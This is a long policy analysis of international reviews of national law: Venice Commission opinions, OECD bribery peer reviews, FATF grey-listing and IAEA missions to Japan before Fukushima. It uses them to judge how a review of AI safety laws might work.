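| Total | 15 of 65 | 4 of 23 | 19 of 88 |

That is about one opinion in five. The true share is probably higher, because the progress reports cover only cases the Commission knew about and laws can take many years to change. The Venice Commission's *Information on the Follow-up* lists a 2024 note on a 2010 opinion about Norway's election law. But "implemented" here means implemented to some extent, so a government that accepted one minor recommendation and ignored the rest could count as a success.

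The result also depends heavily on what one counts. The Commission's official targets include the number of opinions "reflected in national legislation or debates". For 2019 it reported 26 opinions delivered and 26 reflected in this way, but it could name only four that had been implemented. If a body reviewing AI laws also counted debates, it would appear successful almost regardless of what governments did.

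The evaluators concluded that the Commission has most influence when the government itself asks for an opinion, noting that most of the implemented opinions came from such requests. But states make most of the requests anyway. Of the opinions states requested, 23 percent were implemented, against 17 percent of those requested by Council of Europe bodies. Two more implemented opinions in the Council of Europe group would have reversed the order. Opinions requested by Council of Europe bodies were also implemented more often than those requested by states in 2018, but less often in the next two years. Even if the gap is real, it may be due to the subject of the laws rather than who asked, since the Parliamentary Assembly tends to ask about the most contentious ones. The evidence that a state's own request matters is therefore weak, and the designers of an AI review shouldn't rule out requests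 from others because of it.

The survey results are similarly mixed. Among Commission members, 44 percent thought that changes in member states' rule-of-law legislation and practice were to a large extent due to its work. In a wider group, mostly national officials, diplomats, academics and campaigners, 55 people answered a slightly different question about reforms in their own countries. Of these, 18 percent said the Commission had contributed to substantial reforms, 29 percent to partial ones and 26 percent to almost none, while the rest did not know. Reviewers evidently rate their influence higher than the people they advise do, and the members' answers deserve less weight.

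More information about individual cases is available now than in 2022. The Commission's list contains more than forty follow-up notes from March 2023 to March 2026, on countries from Germany to Mexico, but no overall rate to compare with the figures for 2018 to 2020. The evaluators had recommended an internal system for monitoring results, provided it preserved good relations with member states. Some people they consulted thought that checking on governments went beyond an adviser's mandate and belonged with the Council of Europe's political bodies. An AI review body would also have to choose between monitoring how governments respond to its advice and leaving that to a political body.

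### Why some governments followed it and others did not

The Commission's advice works best when money or EU membership depends on it. Malan and colleagues found that the EU has made following its opinions a requirement in membership negotiations, and that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has made it a condition of lending to countries such as Ukraine. EU financial aid to Georgia and Ukraine came with similar conditions. For a government that needs the money or wants to join, a formally optional opinion becomes close to compulsory. The evaluators credited the Commission's recommendations with several results, including the creation of Ukraine's High Anti-Corruption Court.

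Moldova is probably the clearest case of a government using the Commission's advice. It changed its election law in 2019 in line with the Commission's opinions, and it drew on several other opinions to strengthen the protection of judges in its constitution. There was also a dispute that year over whether the deadline for forming a government had passed. The Commission advised caution in reading the constitution's time limits, and the evaluators reported that people saw this advice as instrumental in the move to a stable government. Moldova was often in contact with the Commission and often asked for help itself.

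Malta had been an EU member since 2004, so the prospect of accession cannot explain why it acted. In December 2019, a year after the opinion, its government appointed the first State Advocate, who took over part of the attorney general's role. Further opinions in 2020 led to more legislation. The murder had caused a public outcry, and both the government and the Parliamentary Assembly had asked for the review. It is hard to say how much the opinion added to the domestic pressure, but it gave the government a specific list of changes to make.

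Poland was also in the EU, but the Commission mostly failed there. Its reviews of Polish laws had become part of a polarised domestic dispute. The evaluators found some changes in line with its recommendations, but most of the laws it had examined were still in force with no change they could trace to its opinions. The Commission used the same procedure in Poland as in Malta, and the difference was whether the government wanted to do what it recommended. Half of the wider survey group named political opposition to the Commission's involvement as the main obstacle to its work.

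Serbia's parliament amended five laws on courts and prosecutors on 28 January 2026, before the Commission had reviewed the changes. In April, Leblanc (2026) reported in *Council of Europe’s Venice Commission criticises reform of judicial system in Serbia* on an urgent opinion requested by the speaker of parliament. The Commission accepted part of the reform but found that other parts weakened safeguards for prosecutors and judges, and it criticised the lack of open debate beforehand. The authorities promised to act on the recommendations, and Serbia has some reason to keep that promise because it is a candidate for EU membership. But to amend a new law, a government must admit a mistake and find time in parliament again. One respondent to the 2022 survey complained that important recommendations usually came after the law had passed. To avoid this, the Commission sometimes sends the government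 a confidential preliminary opinion.

These cases don't suggest that AI reviews would change much in the countries where frontier developers are based. No lender makes its loans depend on the quality of a country's AI safety law. The EU would have some leverage, because a country that joins has to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, but this applies to countries such as Moldova and Serbia, which have no frontier developer. In the United States or China, an opinion would have only the kind of influence that the Venice Commission's opinions had in Malta and Poland, and would depend on whether people in the country wanted the change.

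### The critics and the replies to them

The most cynical objection is that governments request opinions only to get credit for consulting experts, then ignore the advice. Craig, who sits on the Commission as the UK's alternate member, thinks this would be a poor strategy. After making the request, a government can't control what follows, because the rapporteurs analyse the law's defects in detail, talk to its opponents and publish the result. If the government then did nothing, he argues, the embarrassment would outweigh the credit it got for asking. He also notes that governments may fail to carry out recommendations for reasons other than bad faith.

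His argument is only partly convincing, because a government faces this consequence only if people notice. Malan and colleagues found wide press coverage of opinions in eastern Europe but little in western Europe, and at the time nobody was systematically checking what became of the recommendations. Some interviewees said that governments had used opinions to justify what they wanted to do anyway and ignored the parts that didn't suit them. An AI ministry could do this easily, since few journalists would read a long opinion on model evaluations closely enough to notice what the ministry had left out of its press release.

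Another criticism, made in a 2019 article in the Hague Journal on the Rule of Law, is that the Commission presents arrangements that work in one country as a general European standard, when their success may have depended on local habits or institutions. The evaluation partly supports this. Several interviewees said that particular recommendations were not possible under the country's constitution. Some opinions acknowledged this, but in other cases it came to light only later. Polish interviewees thought the visits were too short for the rapporteurs to hear all sides. In Ukraine, the rapporteurs examining a 2017 education law had no access to important court decisions and legal commentary.

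The Commission replies that it shares the experience of other countries and leaves the choice to the government, rather than imposing solutions. In Malta, the rapporteurs allowed for the country's size. The Commission's work on Ukraine better answers the charge of rigidity. In 2011 it criticised draft language laws for protecting Russian at the expense of Ukrainian. Six years later, with two of the same members involved, it found that the education law gave Russian and some other minority languages too little protection, while accepting the government's aim of strengthening Ukrainian. The members seem to have responded to what each law did.

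Standardisation would be a greater danger for AI laws, because reviewers would have only a handful of statutes to compare, most of them in force for less than two years, whereas European constitutional lawyers can draw on dozens of constitutions and decades of judgments. If reviewers treated whatever these statutes have in common as good practice, they might spread a mistake.

Critics also object to how the Commission's rapporteurs and members are chosen. Malan and colleagues found no published account of how the Commission selects rapporteurs for each opinion, though the secretariat has written criteria such as expertise and knowledge of the country. Several interviewees said that domestic politics had influenced some governments' appointments to the Commission. The evaluators proposed that a panel comment confidentially on candidates, with the state making the final decision.

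### What constitutional lawyers could judge in an AI law

South Korea is a member of the Venice Commission, so its government could ask for an opinion on the AI Basic Act without anyone creating a new body. The obvious basis for the review would be the Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), which revises a 2016 version. The checklist covers whether public bodies act within the law, whether people can foresee how the law will apply to them, whether there are safeguards against officials abusing their powers, whether the law treats people equally, and whether they can go to court.

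The Commission could be good at judging whether a law is clear. Constitutional lawyers would ask how a company could know in advance that it met South Korea's tests of state-of-the-art technology and broad, significant risk, and who would settle a dispute with the ministry. Rapporteurs raised a similar concern about Ukraine's education law, whose vague wording they thought would make the new rules hard to apply.

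They could also assess the remedies in a draft law. A company ordered by the ministry to suspend a service needs a quick way to challenge the order, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system needs someone to complain to. The Commission knows how dozens of countries handle such disputes, and its members include judges who decide them. If a draft made developers monitor their users, the Commission could draw on its 2024 report on regulating spyware, which deals with a similar conflict between security and privacy.

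The regulator's independence is a harder case. In Malta the rapporteurs recognised that one office held too many powers, and they would certainly notice that the Korean ministry both promotes and regulates AI. Some of the Commission's standards for judges and for ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against the state, would transfer easily, such as rules on who can dismiss the head of an office. But it is normal for a ministry to regulate an industry, and constitutional law alone rarely forbids it. Reviewers would need evidence about safety, such as the experience of nuclear regulators, to show that the arrangement is dangerous.

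The Commission's knowledge of comparative law would not help it judge whether a law's threshold for training operations would catch the dangerous models, though its lawyers could check the procedure for changing the threshold. They could also check that a statute gives the regulator access to a model, but they couldn't tell whether the tests would find a dangerous capability.

A less obvious limitation is that constitutional lawyers are trained to look first for officials with too much power, because constitutional law is largely meant to restrain the state. A constitutional lawyer reading the IAEA's list of powers for nuclear regulators would first ask about court orders and limits. Those are fair questions, but many AI safety laws are more likely to fail because the regulator can do too little. A law that demanded almost nothing of developers could pass a rule-of-law review with few criticisms.

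The Commission does sometimes find a law too weak. In Romania, it was concerned partly that the amendments could undermine the fight against corruption. This concern had a firm basis because Romania had ratified an anti-corruption treaty, and the rapporteurs could compare the amendments with it. They also relied on states' duties to act under human rights treaties. In an AI case, they might argue that a state has to protect people's lives from a known danger. That argument would probably support a general duty to regulate, but it wouldn't help a legislature decide how often to require model tests.

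The Commission could fill some of these gaps by bringing in specialists. Two outside experts on minority rights helped with the Ukrainian opinion, and staff from the Council of Europe's cybercrime division have worked on others as additional rapporteurs. An engineer who had tested frontier models could join a group and write the technical part. At the plenary, members normally catch one another's mistakes on matters such as judicial appointments, but few of the sixty lawyers there could tell whether the engineer's paragraph on thresholds was wrong.

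## Review by other governments: the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force

A government can often ignore the Venice Commission's advice with little consequence. But in a peer review, the judges are other governments that trade with the reviewed government, need its help in investigations and meet its officials several times a year. They also administer the same kind of law at home, so they can judge whether its excuses are valid.

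Governments have reviewed each other's laws longest on bribery and money laundering. Peer reviewers have helped to get statutes changed even in rich countries that did not need a loan and were not applying to join the EU. They have had much less success getting governments to enforce those statutes.

### How an OECD peer review works

According to Pagani, the OECD carries out dozens of country and thematic reviews a year. Members agree to each review through a decision or treaty and accept its criteria beforehand. These criteria vary widely. The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), which draws on Pagani's study, mentions both internationally agreed policies and legally binding principles.

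The OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, send the government under review a questionnaire. They then usually visit the country with examiners, who are officials from other member countries, to question ministries, companies and outside critics. The secretariat does much of the research and drafting. The draft report goes to a committee of all the members, which settles the final text after the examiners lead the questioning and the government defends itself. Pagani distinguishes this procedure from "peer pressure", the influence it may have on a government that doesn't want to look bad to the others.

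A reviewed government's power to block findings depends on the committee. Most OECD bodies decide by consensus, which gives the government a say in the wording. The OECD surveys most members' economies every two years, and its secretariat revises each draft in consultation with the country concerned. A finance ministry can probably get harsh wording softened during that consultation, but removing the main criticism would be harder because the other members have read the draft.

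An Australian official who had been vice-chair of the committee behind these surveys said in a speech that peer review needs trust, shared information, administrative capacity and legitimacy (Australian Treasury, *Peer review in the context of regional*, 2019). The official warned that neighbouring countries may be more open with each other but may also have old grievances. A review of AI laws among Asian governments would have to take both into account.

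### The Working Group on Bribery

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery is the closest precedent for reviewing AI safety laws, because its reviewers start by judging whether a statute is good enough. The Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires each party to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. American companies had lived under such a ban since 1977, while many European governments tolerated foreign bribes and some made them tax-deductible. A country that was alone in prosecuting its exporters would have handed contracts to their rivals. AI safety laws raise a similar problem. A government will more readily slow its own developers if it can see, through reviews or other means, that others are doing the same.

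The first phase doesn't include a visit to the country. The group consults the government under review, then picks two other parties to lead the examination, and each chooses its own experts. The government answers the questionnaire in English or French, and the secretariat circulates the answers to every member. The lead examiners and the secretariat look for gaps and ask for more information. The whole group then questions the government's delegation and adopts conclusions. The government can't veto them, but the report must fully reflect its objections.

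The OECD says its reviewers assess the "functional equivalence" of what countries do, so governments can meet the standard through different legal means. Reviewers of AI laws would need the same flexibility, because the EU and California regulate frontier developers through very different legal systems.

Later phases concern enforcement. The examiners spend about a week in the country in the second phase and two to four days in the fourth. After a third-phase report, the government must explain in writing within two years what it has done about every recommendation, and the group can demand an oral account of the urgent ones within one year. If the answers are poor, the group can repeat the whole evaluation, write to the responsible minister or send a high-level mission, as it has to Japan, Sweden and Argentina. The OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* also lists a due diligence warning,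 which tells investors to take extra care with the country's companies.

The rules have become stricter. According to an older OECD description, first-phase reports could record differences of opinion among members, and the formal evaluation excluded business and civil society groups. The group now adopts the report even if the reviewed country objects, and in the fourth phase it publicly invites outsiders to send evidence.

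The United Nations has a much softer review for its own anti-corruption treaty. It began in 2010, and its second cycle, launched in 2015, was due to run until at least June 2024. The UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaign groups, urged the UN in *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022) to copy the openness and follow-up of other anti-corruption reviews. Nearly every country is a party to the UN treaty, while the Working Group has 47 members. A worldwide review of AI laws might have to be as soft as the UN's, but a smaller group could start with stricter terms and admit new members later.

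### The United Kingdom before the Bribery Act

When the Anti-Bribery Convention came into force, Britain relied mainly on three statutes passed between 1889 and 1916 and some older judge-made law. The government maintained that these laws were enough, but the Working Group doubted it from the first review, partly because it was unclear whether they covered bribes to foreign officials. Parliament dealt with that point in 2001, in a few sections of an anti-terrorism act.

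Companies were the larger problem because a prosecutor had to show that someone at the very top was personally involved, which is very hard to do with a large company. By late 2008 Britain had not convicted any company of bribing foreign officials.

In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The Working Group responded by ordering an extra evaluation. Its October 2008 report criticised the government for failing, after years of requests, to bring the law into line. The group also warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully.

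A month later the Law Commission, the official body that proposes reforms to English law, published its plan for a new statute. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. Under section 7, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, so prosecutors no longer have to prove what the directors knew. The company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

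The review deserves only part of the credit for these changes, because the Law Commission had already recommended reform in 1998, before the Convention was in force. The government published a draft bill in 2003, which a parliamentary committee rejected as badly drafted, and the Law Commission was consulting on a new plan in 2007. The BAE affair also brought a court challenge from campaigners and an American investigation. Britain would probably have replaced its bribery laws eventually without the OECD.

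The review most likely affected the timing, since a reform that had stalled for ten years went through Parliament within eighteen months of the group's warning. The reviewers' repeated criticism of the rules on corporate liability may also have helped keep a strong company offence in the bill. Germany similarly stepped up enforcement after a corruption scandal at the engineering company Siemens.

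Delegates to the Working Group have told interviewers that a bribery scandal makes their work at home much easier, and that it helps to have the reviewers' list of legal gaps ready when a scandal breaks. This is a good argument for reviewing AI safety laws early. A review published before a serious AI accident might change nothing at first, but legislators could use it if an accident later forced them to act quickly.

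### What governments did with their new laws

Governments have enforced their bribery laws much less consistently than they have passed them. By the end of 2024 the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). That is about 29 people a year across countries that account for more than two-thirds of world exports. Sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year since.

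A country without convictions may simply have few companies that pay bribes, so these totals are weak evidence about any one government. Belgium is a clearer case. After its 2013 review, it gave prosecutors more time to bring cases, widened corporate liability and protected whistleblowers. Yet since that review its courts had convicted only five people and no company had been sanctioned, according to a news report, Belga News Agency's *OECD*. The reviewers asked for more resources for investigations, which changes to the criminal code alone cannot provide.

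Spain has been slower on most points. The Working Group gave it 70 recommendations in 2022. *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (National Law Review, 2025) reported that when the group checked again, Spain had carried out 15, partly carried out 21 and done nothing about 34. Repeated review showed the other members exactly which recommendations remained, but it did not make Spain carry them out.

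The United States is the most serious case. It had lobbied for the Convention, and the anti-corruption group Transparency International long ranked it among the few active enforcers. President Trump froze enforcement of the American foreign bribery law in early 2025, saying it "sounds good on paper" but was a disaster in practice, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*.

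The Justice Department then dropped about half of its open investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In June 2025 it resumed work under guidelines that prioritize serious misconduct and cases involving American economic and security interests. The United States remained a party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. Peer review could not stop the strongest member from changing its policy, and the American example makes it harder for other members to demand prosecutions from Spain or Belgium.

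### How the FATF grades a country

The Financial Action Task Force grades technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Assessors rate a country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations. They rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 results, such as courts punishing money launderers and banks reporting suspicious customers.

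Ferwerda (2018) noted in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that practically every country has an anti-money-laundering framework based on the FATF's 40 Recommendations. The FATF reported in 2022 that technical compliance was 76 percent, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. Most countries' effectiveness grades were still poor.

A country with bad enough grades normally gets about a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF can put it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) describes these countries as having committed to fix their weaknesses within agreed timeframes. Each country has an action plan, and assessors visit to check its reforms before the FATF takes it off the list.

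The FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a separate black list and asks every country to take protective measures against them. It doesn't ask for special measures against countries on the grey list, although banks may be wary of them. In June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, as New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs noted in *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

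After South Africa received a poor evaluation in 2021, its parliament amended five statutes, and the president signed the changes in December 2022. The FATF still put the country on the grey list two months later, mainly because too few serious cases were reaching the courts. South Africa had repaired most of its statutes in about a year, but it took almost three more years to show that investigators and prosecutors were using them, and it came off the list in October 2025.

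### Whether the pressure comes from markets

Many people who study the FATF think the grey list works through banks and investors. The political scientist Julia Morse gave the best-known version of this argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Investors trust the FATF's assessments, so they see a listed country as risky. They may then lend or invest less there, and the government changes its laws to win them back.

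Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF requires. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets, as the theory predicts. Morse expanded the argument in a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which a Lawfare review described as a detailed account of how a technical review process came to shape international finance.

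In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Because grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways, the researchers used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political differences to control for.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The FATF tends to list countries that already have weak institutions, and investors might have been leaving those anyway. Statistical controls account only for measured differences. The estimate could also understate the effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, points out that firms may react while the evaluation is still going on, so a comparison of the months before and after the listing would miss part of the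 effect.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) were more sceptical of the market explanation for the FATF's influence. Their results, which they described as work in progress, agreed with earlier findings that cast doubt on that explanation. They didn't dispute that the FATF has influence, and they discussed other explanations for it.

Morse's evidence on legal change could be right even if the IMF's estimate is too high, because finance ministers may rush a bill through when they expect investors to leave, whether or not many would have done so. The FATF can also count on banks, which have their own reasons to care about its list because they face heavy fines at home for handling dirty money. Nobody plays a similar role for AI safety laws. An AI grey list would have little effect unless a large market, such as the EU, made access to its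 customers depend on it.

### What officials say they respond to

An online survey about the Working Group on Bribery went to 192 state delegates and OECD staff in 2015, and 74 replied. About 76 percent thought that the group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, while 51 percent said the same of public pressure. Of those who answered a question about their own position, nine in ten felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations they had received. Most respondents also said that without the group it would be hard to find out what other countries were doing about foreign bribery. These percentages probably overstate the group's influence, because people who take part in a review have some reason to think it matters and most of those invited did not answer.

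Interviews between 2014 and 2020 showed that the pressure often does not reach beyond the delegate. A justice ministry official may spend an uncomfortable day in Paris defending the country's record and come home wanting results, but the finance ministry, which was not there, doesn't much care. Delegates said they feared a repeat evaluation, which takes up the time of officials in many departments, or a public reprimand that reaches their minister. Some wanted the criticism because they could use it against colleagues who opposed reform.

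The delegates also said they learned a lot from one another, especially about how to investigate cases that cross borders. They understood what the Convention required, but often lacked the prosecutors and money to act on it. After a review, an AI regulator with a handful of staff might likewise know exactly what to do but be unable to do it.

Research on other reviews suggests that the pressure a review puts on governments depends on details of its design and membership. A comparison of five peer reviews found that this pressure varied widely, and that neither the subject nor the host organisation explained the difference. Holding a review of AI laws at the OECD, which already studies countries' AI policies, would therefore not be enough to make it as demanding as the bribery reviews.

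Surveys of officials involved in the United Nations' human rights reviews suggest a trade-off between accuracy and pressure. Participants thought the committees of independent experts gave an accurate picture of each country and useful lessons, but that the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another, was better at putting peer and public pressure on states. Reviewers of AI laws could try to get both by having technical specialists write the assessment and a committee of governments follow up on it. The FATF has a similar arrangement, in which trained assessors write the reports and members decide which countries to list.

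The reviewers' relationship with the country matters too. In the same human rights review, governments criticised their strategic partners less often but accepted criticism from them more readily. Canada might accept blunt criticism more readily from a British examiner than from a Chinese one, if the British examiner was willing to give it.

The Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), has reviewed rules for politicians, judges and police in 48 countries. Its record is better than the Venice Commission's, though the two count different things. By the end of 2022, governments had fully implemented 49.5 percent of GRECO's recommendations on members of parliament, judges and prosecutors, up from 45 percent a year earlier, according to the Council of Europe. That round of evaluations had begun ten years before. GRECO keeps following up with each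 country until it has done enough, and the share rises slowly as parliaments make the changes.

Some members have done much worse than the average. The Council of Europe's first check on progress found that Ireland had implemented one of the eighteen recommendations on ministers and police that GRECO made in 2022. GRECO's report on 2025 still found gaps in how members deal with corruption among senior officials and police forces, according to Politis' *GRECO's 2025 Report Cites Cyprus Reforms as Examples of Good Practice*. The report praised two reforms in Cyprus while the country's compliance procedure remained open.

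A statistical comparison of how GRECO's members responded to its advice on political donations and party accounts found that the main obstacle was politicians' reluctance to accept the political damage at home from changing the rules. Right-of-centre governments complied less on average. Their reluctance makes sense, since GRECO was asking parties to give up secrecy that they found useful. A government that has promised voters an AI boom would face similar political damage for tightening its AI safety law. A reviewer would find it easier to get a definition corrected than to get a new duty imposed on a popular national company.

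Refusing reform can also suddenly become harder. Edwards (2013), in *Can economic surveillance make a difference?*, compared countries in and out of economic crisis and found that governments adopted more of the OECD's economic recommendations during downturns. Like the British case, this suggests that much of a review's effect comes years after publication, when something has gone wrong and a minister needs a plan.

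### What a changed law is worth

Most of the reviews that changed statutes relied on a written rule specifying what the statute must contain. A government could dispute whether its existing law covered bribery of foreign officials, but not whether the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention required it to. Reviewers also followed up, and they could put pressure on officials more senior than the country's delegate. The FATF did this through its grey list, and the OECD Working Group on Bribery did it through repeat evaluations or warnings about the country's companies.

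GRECO repeatedly checks countries against written standards, but it has no comparable threat, and Ireland could leave most of GRECO's recommendations undone without much consequence. Even the stronger reviews worked better when people in the reviewed country already wanted the reform. A review of AI safety laws could copy the return visits and the rule against vetoes fairly easily. The threat and the treaty text defining what a good law must contain would be harder to reproduce.

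Even if the review did change a law, the change might achieve little. Ronald Pol has made this criticism of the FATF. *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (Pol, 2018) argues that the FATF's effectiveness grades mostly measure activity, such as reports and investigations, and so don't show whether there is less crime. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals.

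The 0.1 percent figure is rough, because it depends on guesses about how much money criminals make. It also leaves out crimes that were deterred because laundering the proceeds had become harder, which nobody can count. Even so, Pol's main point stands. After three decades of reviews, the FATF's defenders can show that countries have better laws, but not how much crime those laws have prevented.

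The British case is more encouraging. In 2022 a court fined a British subsidiary of the commodities company Glencore after it pleaded guilty to bribery in several African countries, including offences under section 7. Prosecutors would have had much more trouble with that case under the old law. The fine came twelve years after Parliament passed the act, so judging the reform by its first few years would have meant underrating it. In Belgium, better laws have so far led to few convictions, and that could change only if prosecutors had more time and money.

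An improved statute is therefore useful mainly because it lets a later government, or a braver regulator, do something that was impossible before. Having a power in advance is more useful for AI than for bribery in one respect, because a regulator that discovers a dangerous model may have only days to act and can't wait for parliament to grant it. It is less useful in another, since a power to order changes to a model is useless if nobody in the agency can tell that the model is dangerous.

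By Pol's argument, a review could also do harm. If a country's grade depended on the number of risk assessments its developers filed, the government would have a reason to demand more of them, whether or not anyone read them. Developers would pass the cost on to customers or move staff from testing to writing the documents.

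## Missions of foreign experts: the IAEA

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service relies more on expertise than reviews of bribery or money-laundering laws do. A government that ignores one of those reviews has to explain itself to other governments, but no committee calls a government to account if it does nothing about the findings of the foreign regulators who visit it for the IAEA.

A review of AI safety laws could look much like this, because AI regulators also supervise a few large companies in a technical field. An accident has tested the reviewers' judgement in one country, Japan. A team examined its nuclear regulator in June 2007, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011.

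### How a mission works

The IAEA launched the service in 2006, combining separate reviews of nuclear law, radiation sources, transport and emergency planning. The government chooses the subjects of a mission. Before the mission, the regulator assesses itself by answering a questionnaire on how its laws and practices compare with the IAEA's standards. This is probably useful in itself, since officials can find some of the gaps before the foreign experts arrive.

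A few of the experts come early to check the answers. Before Japan's review, three foreign experts and two IAEA staff spent four days in Tokyo in February 2007. They settled on twelve topics for the main visit, from staffing to ageing reactors, and asked for more documents. Most of the full team are working regulators, so they know from their own work which questions an agency would rather avoid.

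The experts print each finding under the paragraph of the IAEA standard that supports it, so a reader can check whether the criticism follows from the rule. Reviewers of AI laws could copy this layout, but they would need a standard to quote. For example, they would have trouble making a formal finding that an AI regulator was too close to a developer unless an agreed text required regulators to be independent of developers.

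The regulator sees the draft before the team leaves. In Tokyo the experts handed theirs over at 12:30 on a Friday, discussed it with the regulator that evening, went through its comments the next morning and presented their conclusions in the afternoon. This helps to catch mistakes, which are likely when foreign experts work through translators. It also lets the host dispute criticisms the day before the experts fly home, when they have little time to defend them.

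In its 2007 report on Japan, the IAEA called the service "a mutual learning mechanism" that accepts different national ways of regulating. Civil aviation, by contrast, has a mandatory audit programme.

In a follow-up mission, the country reports what it has done about each finding, and a new team decides whether to close the finding. The team can do so before the work is complete if it is confident that the country will finish. In 2020, for example, reviewers closed a suggestion that Japan's regulator cooperate better with other agencies on joint inspections. The regulator was holding joint inspections only for fire protection, and only case by case, although it had also improved its oversight of inspections it delegated to other organisations. Other findings counted in the high closure rate of the IAEA's follow-up missions were probably also closed before the work was finished.

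### What the reviewers found in Japan in 2007

Japan's regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. It belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power. Both were part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose minister signed the reactor licences. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission double-checked NISA's licensing work and wrote many of the guides that NISA used.

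Japan asked the IAEA to review the safety of its nuclear power plants but excluded radiation protection. The team reviewed eight areas but not emergency preparedness, which the service can cover. The ten outside experts came from nine countries, including the United States, China and South Korea. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led them.

The mission lasted six days. On the fourth day, four experts visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. The others interviewed officials and two industry bodies in Tokyo. While preparing the mission, the IAEA had wanted the reviewers to have "sufficient contact with reality" and had suggested meetings with local governments and campaign groups, among others. NISA and the team then agreed on a list of meetings, and the final record of visits includes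 no local governments or campaign groups.

The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and praised 17 good practices. Its first major finding was that Japan had a "comprehensive" legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety. The experts noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. They concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA required in GS-R-1, and only suggested that the legislation could reflect this more clearly.

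The team was firmer about inspections, recommending that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time. The law set the times at which NISA could inspect a plant. Inspectors could enter at other times, but their freedom to question staff or ask for documents then depended partly on what the report calls a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company.

The experts also recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand. Officials reasoned that preventive measures made the plants safe enough, so companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team responded only with a suggestion that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.

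### What the parliamentary inquiry found

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission of inquiry with ten members. Its findings are in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The commission worked for six months, interviewed 1,167 people and had the legal right to obtain documents. It needed that right because NISA did not respond to several requests for evidence about its dealings with the companies.

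The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA therefore knew about the danger when the IAEA's experts came to Tokyo.

| Subject | The IAEA team, 2007 | The parliamentary commission, 2012 |
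|---|---|---|
| Independence | NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency | The regulators' independence "was a mockery", and their lack of expertise led to "regulatory capture" |
| Relations with industry | NISA seemed to overrule companies instead of listening to them, and should build trust | NISA asked companies what they intended before it introduced new rules, and their lobby weakened the rules |
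| Severe accidents | NISA should keep developing its approach | NISA told companies that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and asked them to write the justification |
| Lessons from abroad | Japan was slow to see that foreign incidents mattered until similar ones happened at home | NISA did not pass on American safety measures that might have prevented the accident |

The two groups agreed on lessons from abroad, and the IAEA team had made a formal recommendation about them. They described almost opposite problems in relations with industry. Both could be partly true, since an agency can dictate small technical details to companies while letting them decide whether an expensive new rule is necessary.

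The commission knew in hindsight which warnings had mattered, while the 2007 team had to review a whole regulatory system with no reason to single out tsunamis. But the evidence of collusion came from documents and testimony about what officials had done before the accident, so hindsight can't explain all of the difference.

### What Japan did with the advice

Morimoto and Sawada, in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2021, first published in Japanese in 2011), noted that the government did not ask for a follow-up mission before the accident and criticised the limited scope of the 2007 review.

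They contrasted Japan with Sweden. In 1992 a valve opened by accident at the Swedish Barsebäck plant, and the steam tore off insulation that partly blocked the emergency cooling system. No country had considered this possibility in its safety reviews. The head of the Swedish regulator asked the government to have outsiders examine the regulator's competence, and a team that included former American officials did so in 1994 and 1995. The team judged the regulator's work to be of high quality but found that many procedures were not written down. The regulator then built a quality management system.

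NISA was in a poor position to learn in the same way because its leaders changed so often. It had six heads between January 2001 and August 2011. Kenkichi Hirose, who received the IAEA's experts in June 2007, was replaced that July, five months before the IAEA issued its report. The team had suggested that NISA reconsider how often it moved its senior managers.

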